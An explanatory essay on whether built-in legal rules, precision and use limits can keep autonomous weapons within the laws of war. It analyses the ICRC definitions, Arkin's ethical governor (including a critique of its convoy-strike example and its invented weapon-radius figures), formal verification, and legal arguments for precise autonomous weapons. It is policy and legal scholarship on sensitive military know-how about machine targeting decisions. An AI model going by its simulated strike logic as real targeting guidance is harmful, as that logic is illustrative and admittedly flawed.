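# Can formal rules and machine precision limit the harm done by autonomous weapons?

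## What the laws of war require and what an autonomous weapon does

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. International humanitarian law, or the laws of war, protects civilians from attack during armed conflict and also protects fighters who can no longer fight. Diplomats, scholars and campaigners have argued since 2013 over whether autonomous weapons can operate within that law. Some engineers and lawyers think the weapons could follow it better than soldiers do.

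The definition is essentially that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva organisation that works to reduce suffering in war and strengthen the law that governs it. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (December 2025) also describes how such a weapon works. After a person activates it, its sensors measure heat, movement, shape, weight, sound, radio signals or other features of the surroundings. The weapon strikes when the readings fit a target profile, which is a general pattern that represents a kind of target. The definition excludes weapons that only steer themselves and missiles that lock on to a target someone has already picked.

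A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. A landmine does, because it explodes when a person or vehicle touches it or comes near. So do the close-in guns that most navies use to shoot down incoming missiles, and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Some loitering munitions also meet it. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* describes loitering munitions as expendable uncrewed aircraft that hover over, detect and explode into targets. They fall outside the definition when a human operator picks the target.

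Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the "standard view", which the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch share with the ICRC. They think it is too broad for most debates because it covers both purely mechanical devices and the most sophisticated AI-guided drones. Their objection has some merit, since a good record for guns that shoot down missiles over open sea is weak evidence of how a drone that hunts vehicles in a town will perform.

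Governments did not agree on wording of their own until 4 September 2026, when a United Nations group of governmental experts adopted a description by consensus (analysed in Aurel Sari, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It covers combinations of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack a target with no human operator stepping in, where the attack costs lives. The ICRC's definition does not require loss of life. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac had already called lethality a misleading test in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021), because lethality depends on how people use a weapon and not on its design.

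### From activation to strike

The Harpy is a loitering munition made by the Israeli company IAI. IAI's brochure, *HARPY* (2025), describes it as a "fully autonomous" weapon that searches for, identifies and destroys enemy radars.

A crew launches such a weapon towards an area where it expects to find air-defence radars. The weapon is called "fire and forget" because the crew doesn't need to do anything after launch. The aircraft circles while its seeker scans a wide band of radio frequencies for radars that are transmitting. When a radar switches on, the software compares its signal with the target profile, which for this kind of weapon is the signature of a hostile radar. If the signal fits, the aircraft dives on the source and explodes.

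At launch, the crew knows the search area, roughly how long the aircraft can stay in the air, and what kind of signal will trigger it. The crew does not know which radar will trigger it, when, exactly where that radar will be, or who will be nearby. A mobile radar may have been moved next to a block of flats since the last reconnaissance photograph.

Boulanin and colleagues trace this ignorance to how the weapons work. Because the surroundings partly trigger the strike, people can decide to use force earlier than they would with other weapons, and they base that decision on assumptions about later conditions. In return, militaries get a weapon that reacts faster and keeps working without a communications link.

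How much the user is missing varies widely. A sailor who supervises a missile-defence gun can watch the incoming missile and cancel the attack, while a person who lays a mine may have left the country before anyone steps on it. According to the ICRC, militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and a human operator supervises almost all of the weapons in real time. Mines are the main exception. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons directly against people. That can be true only if "fully autonomous" excludes anti-personnel mines, which fit the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons.

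### The rules

The rules that matter most here are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC finds the same core rules in customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians. Article 48 states this basic rule, and Article 51 gives the details. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at one, and attacks whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

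The proportionality rule applies to attacks on lawful targets that may also harm civilians. Articles 51 and 57 forbid an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The attacker must therefore forecast both the harm and the advantage. Whether the attack is lawful under this rule depends on what could be expected beforehand, even if it kills more people than expected or nobody at all. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for "excessive" and gives no common unit for comparing lives with military advantage.

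Article 57 requires precautions before and during an attack. Those who plan or decide on the attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as possible, and give warning where circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must attack the one that endangers civilians least. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. An operator who cannot recall the weapon will struggle to meet this last duty, and the ICRC argues that the rule may sometimes oblige a commander to choose a different weapon that a person can still stop.

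Article 41 protects people who are hors de combat, French for "out of the fight". A fighter is hors de combat once he is captured, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. He loses the protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. The article covers anyone the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as hors de combat. The drafters did not have to decide in 1977 how much a machine should recognise.

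The law places these duties on soldiers and commanders, not on weapons. The ICRC reasons that, because nobody need intervene after activation, each strike is an attack that began at activation. On this view, the commander must make sure in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. Not everyone agrees on when an attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues describe a deeper disagreement over whether the law regulates only effects, so that any mix of people and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful, or also requires people to make the evaluations themselves. A good enough machine could satisfy the law on the first reading, but no technical improvement would remove the need for human evaluation on the second.

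### Warships, lorries and houses

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". All other objects are civilian objects.

Warships, tanks, fighter jets and military radars contribute to the fighting by their nature. Navies build warships to fight, and the ships serve that purpose on patrol as well as in battle. A lorry contributes only while an army uses it, for example to carry soldiers or shells, and it becomes a civilian object again when the army hands it back. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carried military personnel for a time but had returned to purely civilian service before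 the strike. A house, too, contributes only while troops use it, for example as a post. In case of doubt, Article 52 requires the attacker to treat a house, a school or a place of worship as civilian.

This matters for autonomous weapons because time passes between activation and strike. A warship will almost certainly still be a warship an hour later, and its signature differs from a merchant ship's. But the lorry is a target because of its cargo and task, which can't be identified from its outline. The ICRC warns that a weapon set to strike enemy soldiers' utility trucks carries a high risk of striking similar trucks full of fleeing civilians, and it wants a treaty that confines autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

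Even those are not perfectly stable. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in defence of autonomous weapons, mentions in passing that ships at sea can signal surrender by lowering their flags. A target profile that consists of a hull's outline would miss the lowered flag.

### Hitting the target and picking the right one

People who call a weapon "accurate" may mean hit accuracy, which is how close the weapon lands to its aim point, or identification accuracy, which is how often the thing aimed at is what the attacker or the software took it to be.

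*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes how some anti-tank weapons find armoured vehicles by radar and may attack civilian construction vehicles working in the area. If such a weapon hits the centre of a bulldozer, its aim is perfect but it has misidentified the target, and better steering would only make the driver's death more certain. The opposite failure occurs when a weapon correctly identifies a tank but lands forty metres away in a home.

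According to the article, the bulldozer error does not make the weapon unlawful, and even the particular use may be lawful if destroying the tanks was critical and no more discriminate weapon was available. The ICRC takes a stricter view and considers an attack indiscriminate if commanders activate a weapon against troop carriers where they could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it.

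The ICRC also breaks a weapon's performance into parts, which helps to locate a fault. The target profile must correspond to a real military objective, the sensor must pick up the information the profile calls for, and the software or fuse must respond to it reliably. The strike must then land where it should, which is the only part that concerns hit accuracy. A weapon can get every part right and destroy the intended radar but still kill a family next door, which is a question of proportionality rather than accuracy.

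### Three ways to limit the harm

Proposals for limiting the harm done by autonomous weapons rely on three tools. Built-in rules are legal or military constraints that programmers write into the weapon's software. Greater precision comes from better sensors and steering, often combined with smaller warheads. Use limits are restrictions people set on a weapon's targets, area, duration and number of strikes.

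A hypothetical munition that hunts radars could have rules built into its software, which might store a map of hospitals and block any dive that would end within 200 metres of one. Greater precision might mean a seeker that can tell a military radar from a civilian airport's, or a warhead small enough to leave the next building standing. A commander might also limit the munition's use by releasing it only over a stretch of sea, for forty minutes and a single strike.

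In practice the tools overlap, since a search area that a commander types in before launch also ends up in the software. They differ in who makes the legal judgement and when. Programmers who write built-in rules must foresee the situation, perhaps years ahead, and the weapon applies their answer on the spot. A commander who sets use limits narrows the range of possible situations until it is small enough to judge in advance. Precision involves no legal judgement. It brings the result closer to what somebody intended, even if the intention was unlawful or mistaken. The ICRC is wary of precision for another reason. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it observes that promoters of new weapons often promise precision, while today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought widespread devastation.

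### Software that recommends

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets to people, who then decide whether to attack. An autonomous weapon could use the same image-recognition program, but a match would trigger the use of force without that decision. In a decision-support system, a person sees the proposed target, place and time, and either checks the match or approves it without checking. Evidence about how well such software recognises targets is therefore also relevant to autonomous weapons, although human checks may have caught some of the errors.

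The ICRC excludes decision-support systems from its analysis of autonomous weapons. The boundary is less clear under the wording that the UN experts adopted, which depends on what a combination of components is *capable* of. Sari points out in EJIL: Talk! that, read literally, this wording might make a sensor or an analytical program in a military network part of an autonomous weapon simply because it could feed data to one.

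### The dispute

Some people, including the roboticist Ronald Arkin, want weapons to have built-in software that blocks unlawful strikes, such as his "ethical governor". Others argue that commanders can use precise autonomous weapons lawfully and that these weapons will spare civilians. Critics of both positions argue that no set of rules can capture the judgement that the law requires. The ICRC and many states would rather limit where, when and against what people use the weapons.

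Much of the disagreement depends on three questions of fact: whether machines can reliably identify lawful targets, whether anyone can calculate proportionality, and whether greater precision has reduced civilian harm in wars where armies have had it.

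## The case for building legal rules into the weapon

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the best-known advocate of built-in rules. He points out that soldiers have killed civilians and prisoners throughout history, even after good training. He argues that a robot could fall well short of perfection and still break the law less often than human soldiers do.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin gives six reasons to expect that robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, because its commander can accept losing it, so it can wait when a soldier unsure about a figure in a doorway might shoot first. Engineers can leave out the anger and fear that cloud people's judgement. Software need not have the human tendency, under stress, to bend new information to fit an existing belief, which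 Arkin thinks contributed to the US warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots may come to carry sensors, such as radar that sees through walls, that are better than human eyes and ears. They can also combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. Finally, a robot working beside soldiers could report their abuses, and its presence alone might make them behave better.

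Some of Arkin's reasons are stronger than others. Weapons already have no fear of death or desire for revenge. Better sensors and faster data fusion are forecasts, as Arkin acknowledges. His list of unsolved problems includes software that tells combatants from noncombatants better than people do. The reporting of abuses depends on whether the army wants the reports.

The benefit of a robot that needn't protect itself also depends on whom it replaces. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone may sit on another continent and risks nothing by waiting, so a drone that picks its own targets has no advantage over that pilot in self-preservation. Arkin replies that distance causes its own problems. He describes "numbed killing" by people who never see their victims, and cites press reports that faulted drone crews for civilian deaths in Afghanistan. He may be right, but evidence about frightened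 riflemen doesn't support his argument about drone crews.

Arkin (2015) proposed using autonomous weapons only on specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter. The software would then have to meet moral standards only in the situations its designers had in mind, which he calls "bounded morality". The robots would fight in high-intensity wars between states and stay out of counterinsurgencies, so they would meet few civilians. They would work alongside soldiers, and people could override them at any moment. He supported a moratorium on developing and deploying the weapons until researchers had established whether the humanitarian benefit was achievable, and he was willing to accept a ban if it was not.

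One of his arguments from 2015 is weak. He wrote that if researchers declared the goal unattainable even on narrow missions, he would take them to mean that artificial intelligence in general is unattainable. But a highly intelligent machine might still have no way to find out who is inside a house.

### The survey of troops in Iraq

Arkin takes his main modern evidence about soldiers from *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), by the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General. A small team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between August and October 2006, according to Harben's report for the army, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007). The survey was the first in the series to ask about battlefield ethics.

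About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants by unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% of each group thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. Just under 10% said their unit modified the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force, to accomplish the mission. Fewer than half would report a team member for unethical behaviour. More than a quarter had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do, despite ethics training. Soldiers with high levels of anger or combat experience were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

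Published versions of the figures differ somewhat. Arkin's list implies that 55% of soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, while Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, give 44% for the same survey. They also give 13% of soldiers for unnecessary property damage alone, which is hard to reconcile with a total of about 10% for damage and assault together. The general picture still holds, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

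The survey shows that many troops in a hard war held attitudes at odds with the law, and that a minority admitted to acting badly. It is weaker evidence about what the rest did. According to *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007), the army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, told reporters that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them. If she meant mistreatment of any kind, the 10% who admitted to it contradict her. Her remark makes more sense if she meant only torture, on which the published findings record opinions, not acts.

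Arkin's argument needs evidence about decisions to attack. Smashing property and kicking people are serious, but they happen during house searches, which an autonomous weapon would not take over. The published findings don't measure how often troops fired at the wrong person, or how many civilian deaths came from rage rather than honest mistakes. If most came from mistakes, removing anger would save few people. The survey also comes from a counterinsurgency, the kind of war from which Arkin would exclude the robots.

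His conclusion that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war in battle, "even when trained", also looks too pessimistic. Warner and colleagues evaluated a training programme for an infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq. Officers and sergeants spent 60 to 90 minutes with small groups, discussing scenes from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Before the training, 13.6% of 397 surveyed soldiers reported unnecessarily damaging or destroying private property, compared with 5.0% of 421 about three months afterwards. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

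The study had no comparison brigade without the training, and soldiers may have repeated on the form the right answers their own leaders had just given them. Even so, a fall of nearly two-thirds after such a short session suggests that armies had not exhausted the ordinary remedies. The study also found that the frequency and intensity of combat predicted misconduct better than anything else. This supports Arkin's case, since machines that took over the heaviest fighting might spare soldiers the experiences associated with the worst behaviour.

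### How the ethical governor works

In 2009 Arkin and two colleagues built a prototype of the ethical governor with funding from the US Army Research Office. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. If the governor classes a proposed use of force as unethical, it blocks it, and the aircraft continues its mission without firing. The governor also sends the reason to the planning software and a human operator.

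In the general design, the perception system assigns each candidate target a class, such as "combatant", and a certainty, λ. People set a threshold, τ, for each class before the mission. If λ reaches τ, the software can record the statement "target is discriminated", meaning that it has distinguished the target from civilians. Maps, mission orders and outside intelligence supply other statements, such as that the target is inside the permitted zone or near a hospital. The software recomputes these statements whenever another part of the system proposes an action.

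Turning a probability into a true-or-false statement discards information. With a threshold of 0.90, targets at 0.91 and 0.99 both count as "true", and a rule that uses only that statement cannot treat the less certain target with more care.

The governor then checks the prohibitions. It keeps the laws of war in long-term memory and the rules of engagement for the current mission in short-term memory. Each rule is a logical formula. The rule that protects cultural property, for instance, is true when the target is discriminated and lies close to a cultural landmark. The governor blocks the attack if any active prohibition is true.

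The governor then checks the obligations, which are orders to use force, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. At least one must be true. A target that breaks no prohibition is therefore still safe if no order requires an attack on it. Leaving aside the separate conditions that someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, the test so far is:

**D and not (F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₘ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₙ)**

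Here D is the statement that the target is discriminated, the Fs are prohibitions and the Os are obligations.

The weapon holds its fire if it lacks evidence for an obligation, but it may attack if it lacks evidence for a prohibition. The formula about the hospital, for example, is false both when there is no hospital and when there is one that no map or sensor has picked up. A more cautious design would require positive evidence that no hospital is nearby, but it would also block many more lawful strikes.

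If a target is hors de combat because of surrender or wounds, the algorithm has the governor reclassify the target as a noncombatant and notify friendly forces to take a prisoner. But another part of the system has to recognise the surrender first.

The design also guards against tampering by requiring "two-key" permission for changes to the stored laws of war, so no single officer can make them. This would do little against a government that wanted to terrorise a town, since that government would hold both keys. Arkin observes that revenge, genocidal thinking and the wish to punish a population are alien to artificial intelligence, but the people who write its orders can have these motives.

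### The search for a weapon and a release point

If the attack passes the logical test, the governor looks for a way to carry it out. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every release position from which that weapon would do so. It throws out positions that break a prohibition. For each of the others it estimates the "carnage", meaning damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops, and it keeps the position with the lowest estimate. Then it checks the expected collateral damage against the importance of the target, using this table:

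| Military necessity (1 low, 5 high) | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

If the damage is acceptable, the governor permits the strike. If not, it moves to a less effective weapon and searches again, and it blocks the attack when no weapon is left.

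The designers made these values up for the demonstration, so the table shouldn't be read as their view of the law. Its bottom row permits any level of collateral damage when the target is important enough. Under the legal rule, even an attack on the enemy's supreme headquarters is unlawful if the attacker can expect excessive civilian harm. A programmer could add a limit, but somebody would still have to decide how many deaths count as "low", as armies that use casualty cut-off values already do.

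Arkin and his colleagues tested the prototype in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. In one test, an uncrewed aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The soldiers were inside a permitted zone, and the aircraft's control software proposed an attack. The governor blocked the strike because it classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark. The landmark rule depended on the location, so it would not have applied to a funeral in an ordinary field.

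### The convoy

In the other published test, the aircraft carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs and met a small enemy convoy. A hospital stood a short distance to the west, a heavily populated apartment building stood to the north, and a taxi was parked to the south. The target had a military necessity of 2, so the table allowed at most low collateral damage.

The governor worked with these invented weapon figures:

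| Weapon | Chance of destroying a small convoy | Radius for enemy casualties | Radius for civilian casualties | Radius for structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

No prohibition ruled out the convoy as a target, and an order to engage enemy convoys created an obligation to attack it. The governor chose the GBU-12 and began to test release positions. It rejected one because the bomb would have damaged the hospital. It also ruled out any position from which the bomb would damage the apartment building, since that would exceed the permitted harm. It then found one that left both buildings standing. The people in the taxi might still die, but the governor classed this as low collateral damage and permitted the strike.

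The problem is that the governor tested the buildings against the table's radius for structural damage, which is 500 feet (about 150 metres). The table's radius for civilian casualties is 2,000 feet (about 610 metres), which covers sixteen times the area. A hospital 600 feet from the explosion would pass the building test, even though its patients, its staff and everyone in the street outside would be well inside the zone where the prototype's figures predict civilian casualties.

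Moving the bomb may not help. It must land within 1,000 feet of the convoy to destroy it, so any building within 1,000 feet of the convoy would be at most 2,000 feet from the explosion. The published description gives the buildings' directions and calls the hospital close, but gives no distances. If the hospital stood within 1,000 feet of the convoy, no release position could have both destroyed the convoy and kept the hospital outside the civilian casualty radius.

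The governor did estimate civilian casualties separately, and it reported potential deaths only in the taxi. That would be correct if both buildings were more than 2,000 feet from the explosion, or if the estimate assumed that walls protect the people behind them. A military lawyer would want to know which. If neither is true, the program classed a strike as "low" and approved it even though it endangered a hospital and a block of flats.

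The choice of weapon is questionable too. The algorithm stops searching at the first weapon that passes the table, so it finds the least harmful place to drop the most effective bomb, which may still be far more harmful than a smaller weapon. On the prototype's figures, a Hellfire missile endangers civilians only within 20 feet. If each of the four missiles had an independent 20% chance of success, firing all of them would destroy the convoy about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), against 90% for a single bomb. The algorithm never compared these options, because the bomb had already passed. Under the duty of precautions, a commander should consider whether the extra 31 percentage points justify the danger to the people in the taxi. The same question arises under the "principle of double intention", which the designers took from the philosopher Michael Walzer and which requires attackers to accept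 some disadvantage to themselves in order to reduce civilian harm.

A better program could fix these faults by checking whether people are within the casualty radius and comparing all the weapons before choosing one. But the example shows that software can appear to follow the rules and still contain an error, and that a reader needs the weapon data to find it.

In simulation, with made-up weapon data, the prototype showed that a program can store prohibitions and orders, apply them to a proposed attack and block the attack when a rule requires it. Its designers made what they called a "major assumption", that accurate target discrimination is achievable despite the confusion of war, and in the simulation the convoy was already identified as an enemy convoy.

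### What a formal proof can guarantee

The demonstrations showed the governor handling particular scenes. Formal verification would go further. It is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, and for a layer of simple logical rules it is quite feasible. If the rules depend on 20 yes-or-no statements, there are 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, and a computer can check them all. For the ethical governor, the central theorem might read:

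*For every proposed action and every set of input statements, if any active prohibition is true of those statements, the output contains no lethal action.*

Proof that the weapon's software follows its written rules would rule out forgotten cases, contradictory branches and slips in the code. After a bad strike, investigators could set those errors aside and look instead at the sensors, the maps, the wording of the rules or the hardware.

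The theorem, though, covers only the statements given to the program, which may not match what is on the ground. If the sensors and maps together missed one hospital in fifty, a perfectly verified governor would treat 2% of hospitals as if they were not there. The proof would still be valid in every case, because the program would have correctly applied its rule to a false input.

A proof also cannot establish that the specification states the law correctly. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues describe proportionality in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* as avoiding more force than the military objective requires. The rule in Additional Protocol I instead compares expected civilian harm with the military advantage. An attack next to a school could use the minimum force needed and still be disproportionate. Software proven to follow the paper's definition could permit that attack.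 Better drafting would fix this mistake, but some critics think no specification could capture all of the law.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies formally specified rules to autonomous systems in general. The rules cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. Software enforces them while the system runs, steering it to stay within "ethics-respectful" regions of its possible states. For a weapon, this method would have the same limit, because the software can keep the weapon inside the permitted region only as far as its sensors correctly detect where it is and who is nearby.

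### Designs after the governor

Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz, two researchers in Australia, proposed a much smaller set of rules, which they call "minimally just". Their software would only block attacks on people and objects that are clearly protected, such as a vehicle with a red cross, a known protected site or a person making a recognised sign of surrender. People would remain responsible for everything else, including judging whether a strike is lawful.

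This version requires less of the technology, and its mistakes do less damage. If the software misses a red cross, the weapon does what it would have done without the software, and a false detection makes it spare a target. The layer could still make things worse if commanders relied on it and checked less carefully themselves, and an enemy could paint red crosses on its lorries. But of the built-in rules proposed, these have the best claim to improve on existing weapons, because they can only prevent strikes.

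Jonathan Kwik, Tomasz Zurek and Tom van Engers took the more ambitious approach, setting out the legal tests a military device would need to pass when selecting a target and the variables each test requires. They combined these in the structure of a hypothetical targeting system. Making the variables explicit lets a lawyer see which facts the machine would need, though someone must still supply them.

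Don Brutzman and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School moved most of the checking to before launch. People define the mission, including its ethical constraints, using a mission ontology, which is a formal vocabulary for goals, vehicles and constraints, with rules for how these fit together. Software then checks that the definition is consistent and that the particular vehicle can carry out the mission. The team tested the idea in computer simulations. The people who approve the mission make the main judgements in advance, which brings the design close to use limits.

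More recent American work has shifted from building governors to measuring weapons. DARPA (2024), the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, awarded seven contracts under a programme called ASIMOV, after the science-fiction writer who invented the Three Laws of Robotics. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes it as a two-phase, 24-month programme. The contractors are developing benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme does not build weapons or write algorithms for them. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." DARPA also funded another benchmark, *REBAR* (2026), short for Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness.

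Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, also funded by DARPA, reused the scenario with the convoy, the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi, this time as a test for scoring other weapons. A simulator generates many variants of the mission, and the score combines the difficulty of the case, the weapon's documented capabilities and its behaviour in the simulation. A score of 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means that it meets the legal minimum, as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers are percentage improvements on that minimum, and letters mark further merits, such as an "A" for the principle of double intention.

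Running many variants is clearly better than running two hand-picked scenes. It might well have exposed the problem with the casualty radius, if the scoring counted the people inside the buildings. But a single number is easy to misuse, because a commander who sees a score of 2 may not ask which towns, sensors and enemy tricks the simulator left out.

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) addresses a different step: deciding how much weight a weapon should give to considerations such as protecting its own forces and proportionality. It proposes a way to derive the weights automatically and tries it on a synthetic autonomous weapon. Sixteen years after the governor, researchers were still assuming the hardest part, since this weapon has "trusted" target recognition and tracking and can supply reliable scores for proportionality.

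*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most elaborate scheme for putting orders into a machine. The rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan would become clauses, each pairing a paragraph of the written order with a rule that software can execute. A separate component would check every action against the clauses and allow it, deny it or refer it to a named commander. In a physical system, a dedicated chip would enforce these decisions, even after the radio link failed. The weapon would lose its authority outside the area, time and target types that the commander had set. Some kinds of attack would need permission from each of several officers' systems.

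Much of this is meant to make limits on use hard to evade, and it would leave investigators a record of who authorised what. The component would also reject intelligence whose origin or integrity it could not verify. Such a check can show that a photograph came from the right drone unaltered, but not that the lorry in it belongs to the enemy. The worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

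None of these projects has reported putting its rules into a weapon in service. The governor ran in a simulator, the Dutch and Australian proposals are designs, and ASIMOV produces tests. Armed forces publish little about their targeting software, so a weapon with similar rules built in may exist. This does not apply to simple stored limits, such as a search area, which need no ethical governor.

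## The case that precise autonomous weapons can be used lawfully and spare civilians

Arkin wants a weapon that stores and applies the law, but other writers think this is unnecessary. International humanitarian law puts duties on people, and nobody expects an artillery shell to tell a soldier from a civilian. If a commander knows what a weapon will do in a particular place and uses it only where the result is lawful, the weapon can be fairly simple.

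Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and laws of war at Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that critics ask the wrong question when they ask whether autonomous weapons can comply with distinction. Using a weapon that nobody could direct at a military objective is always unlawful. For other weapons, lawfulness depends on the particular attack. A commander has to consider what the weapon does reliably, what it does badly, and whether anything in the area is likely to set off its known mistakes.

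### Judgement before launch

*Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014) separates whether a weapon is lawful in itself from whether a particular use of it is lawful. Anderson and Waxman are American law professors, and Reisner once headed the Israeli military's international law department. A weapon is unlawful everywhere if it is indiscriminate by nature, if it causes fighters unnecessary suffering, or if nobody can control its effects, as with a released virus. None of these tests rules out a weapon merely because it is autonomous. Whether a use is lawful depends on the circumstances, so a weapon that can barely tell civilian from military targets may be lawful in air combat over the open ocean and unlawful in a city.

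Anderson and his co-authors argue that commanders would take most precautions while planning, since the people who carry out a strike often know little about the wider operation. But they think precautions may be the hardest duty for a machine to meet when operating alone among civilians. They call such independence "a long way away, if not entirely fanciful". Their defence therefore applies better to war at sea than to fighting in a town.

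They also argue that automation makes attacks more precise by shortening the time between identifying a target and striking it, which gives civilians less time to wander in. Automation does help in that way, but an autonomous weapon can also lengthen the time between the commander's assessment and the strike. For example, a drone may fire a second after it spots a lorry, but the decision to attack may rest on a judgement that somebody made six hours earlier.

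Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, reads Article 57 as prescribing an analysis without saying that a human must perform it. On his reading, the law would allow a machine to do the analysis if it could do so at least as well as a person. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, who said in 2019 that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system".

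One objection is that Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and those are people. Jensen accepts this but reads the phrase broadly. At the conference that drafted the treaty, Switzerland complained that the wording might burden junior officers with the high command's decisions, but most delegations wanted a single provision for every level. So the duty applies to the generals who send an autonomous weapon into battle, and Jensen extends responsibility to the people who develop and approve it.

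He borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot attacks a position that bad weather hides from view. The pilot relies on the aircraft's computer and on other people, who have chosen the target, checked the intelligence and consulted a lawyer. Armed forces routinely attack this way, and the pilot's poor view doesn't make the attack unlawful.

The example shows that the person who releases a weapon need not be the one who judges the target, but it doesn't show that nobody has to. Somebody had examined that position before the pilot took off, whereas nobody has examined the particular radar that a Harpy will find. Jensen's argument therefore works only if a machine performs the analysis or a commander's advance analysis covers everything the weapon might find.

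He also sets stricter requirements for the weapon than Wood does. An autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack when outside information or its own sensors show that the attack has become unlawful, and states may not use one that cannot apply distinction. An anti-tank weapon that confuses bulldozers with tanks would probably fail this test, though Wood would still let a commander use it in some places.

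### The command centre

Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Most of the people inside are military, but they usually include five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. A few dozen people work in the office building next door during the day. Destroying the centre would bring a large military advantage, and Wood supposes that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate.

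The attacker can drop a precision-guided bomb or send in an autonomous drone, a small quadcopter with a firearm. The drone's software recognises combat dress with high reliability and carried weapons with medium reliability. The commander knows that it will sometimes mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

| Expected result | Bomb | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers killed | All | All |
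| Civilians killed inside | 5 to 10 (everyone) | 3 to 5 |
| Danger to the office next door | Small | None, if the drone stays in its area |
| Within the assumed limit of 20 deaths | Yes | Yes |

Article 57 requires attackers to choose weapons with a view to keeping civilian harm as low as possible. Wood considers a commander who could achieve the same objective with either a drone or a bomb, but would kill fewer civilians with the drone. He concludes that the law requires the commander to use the drone, unless the army needs to save it for a later mission.

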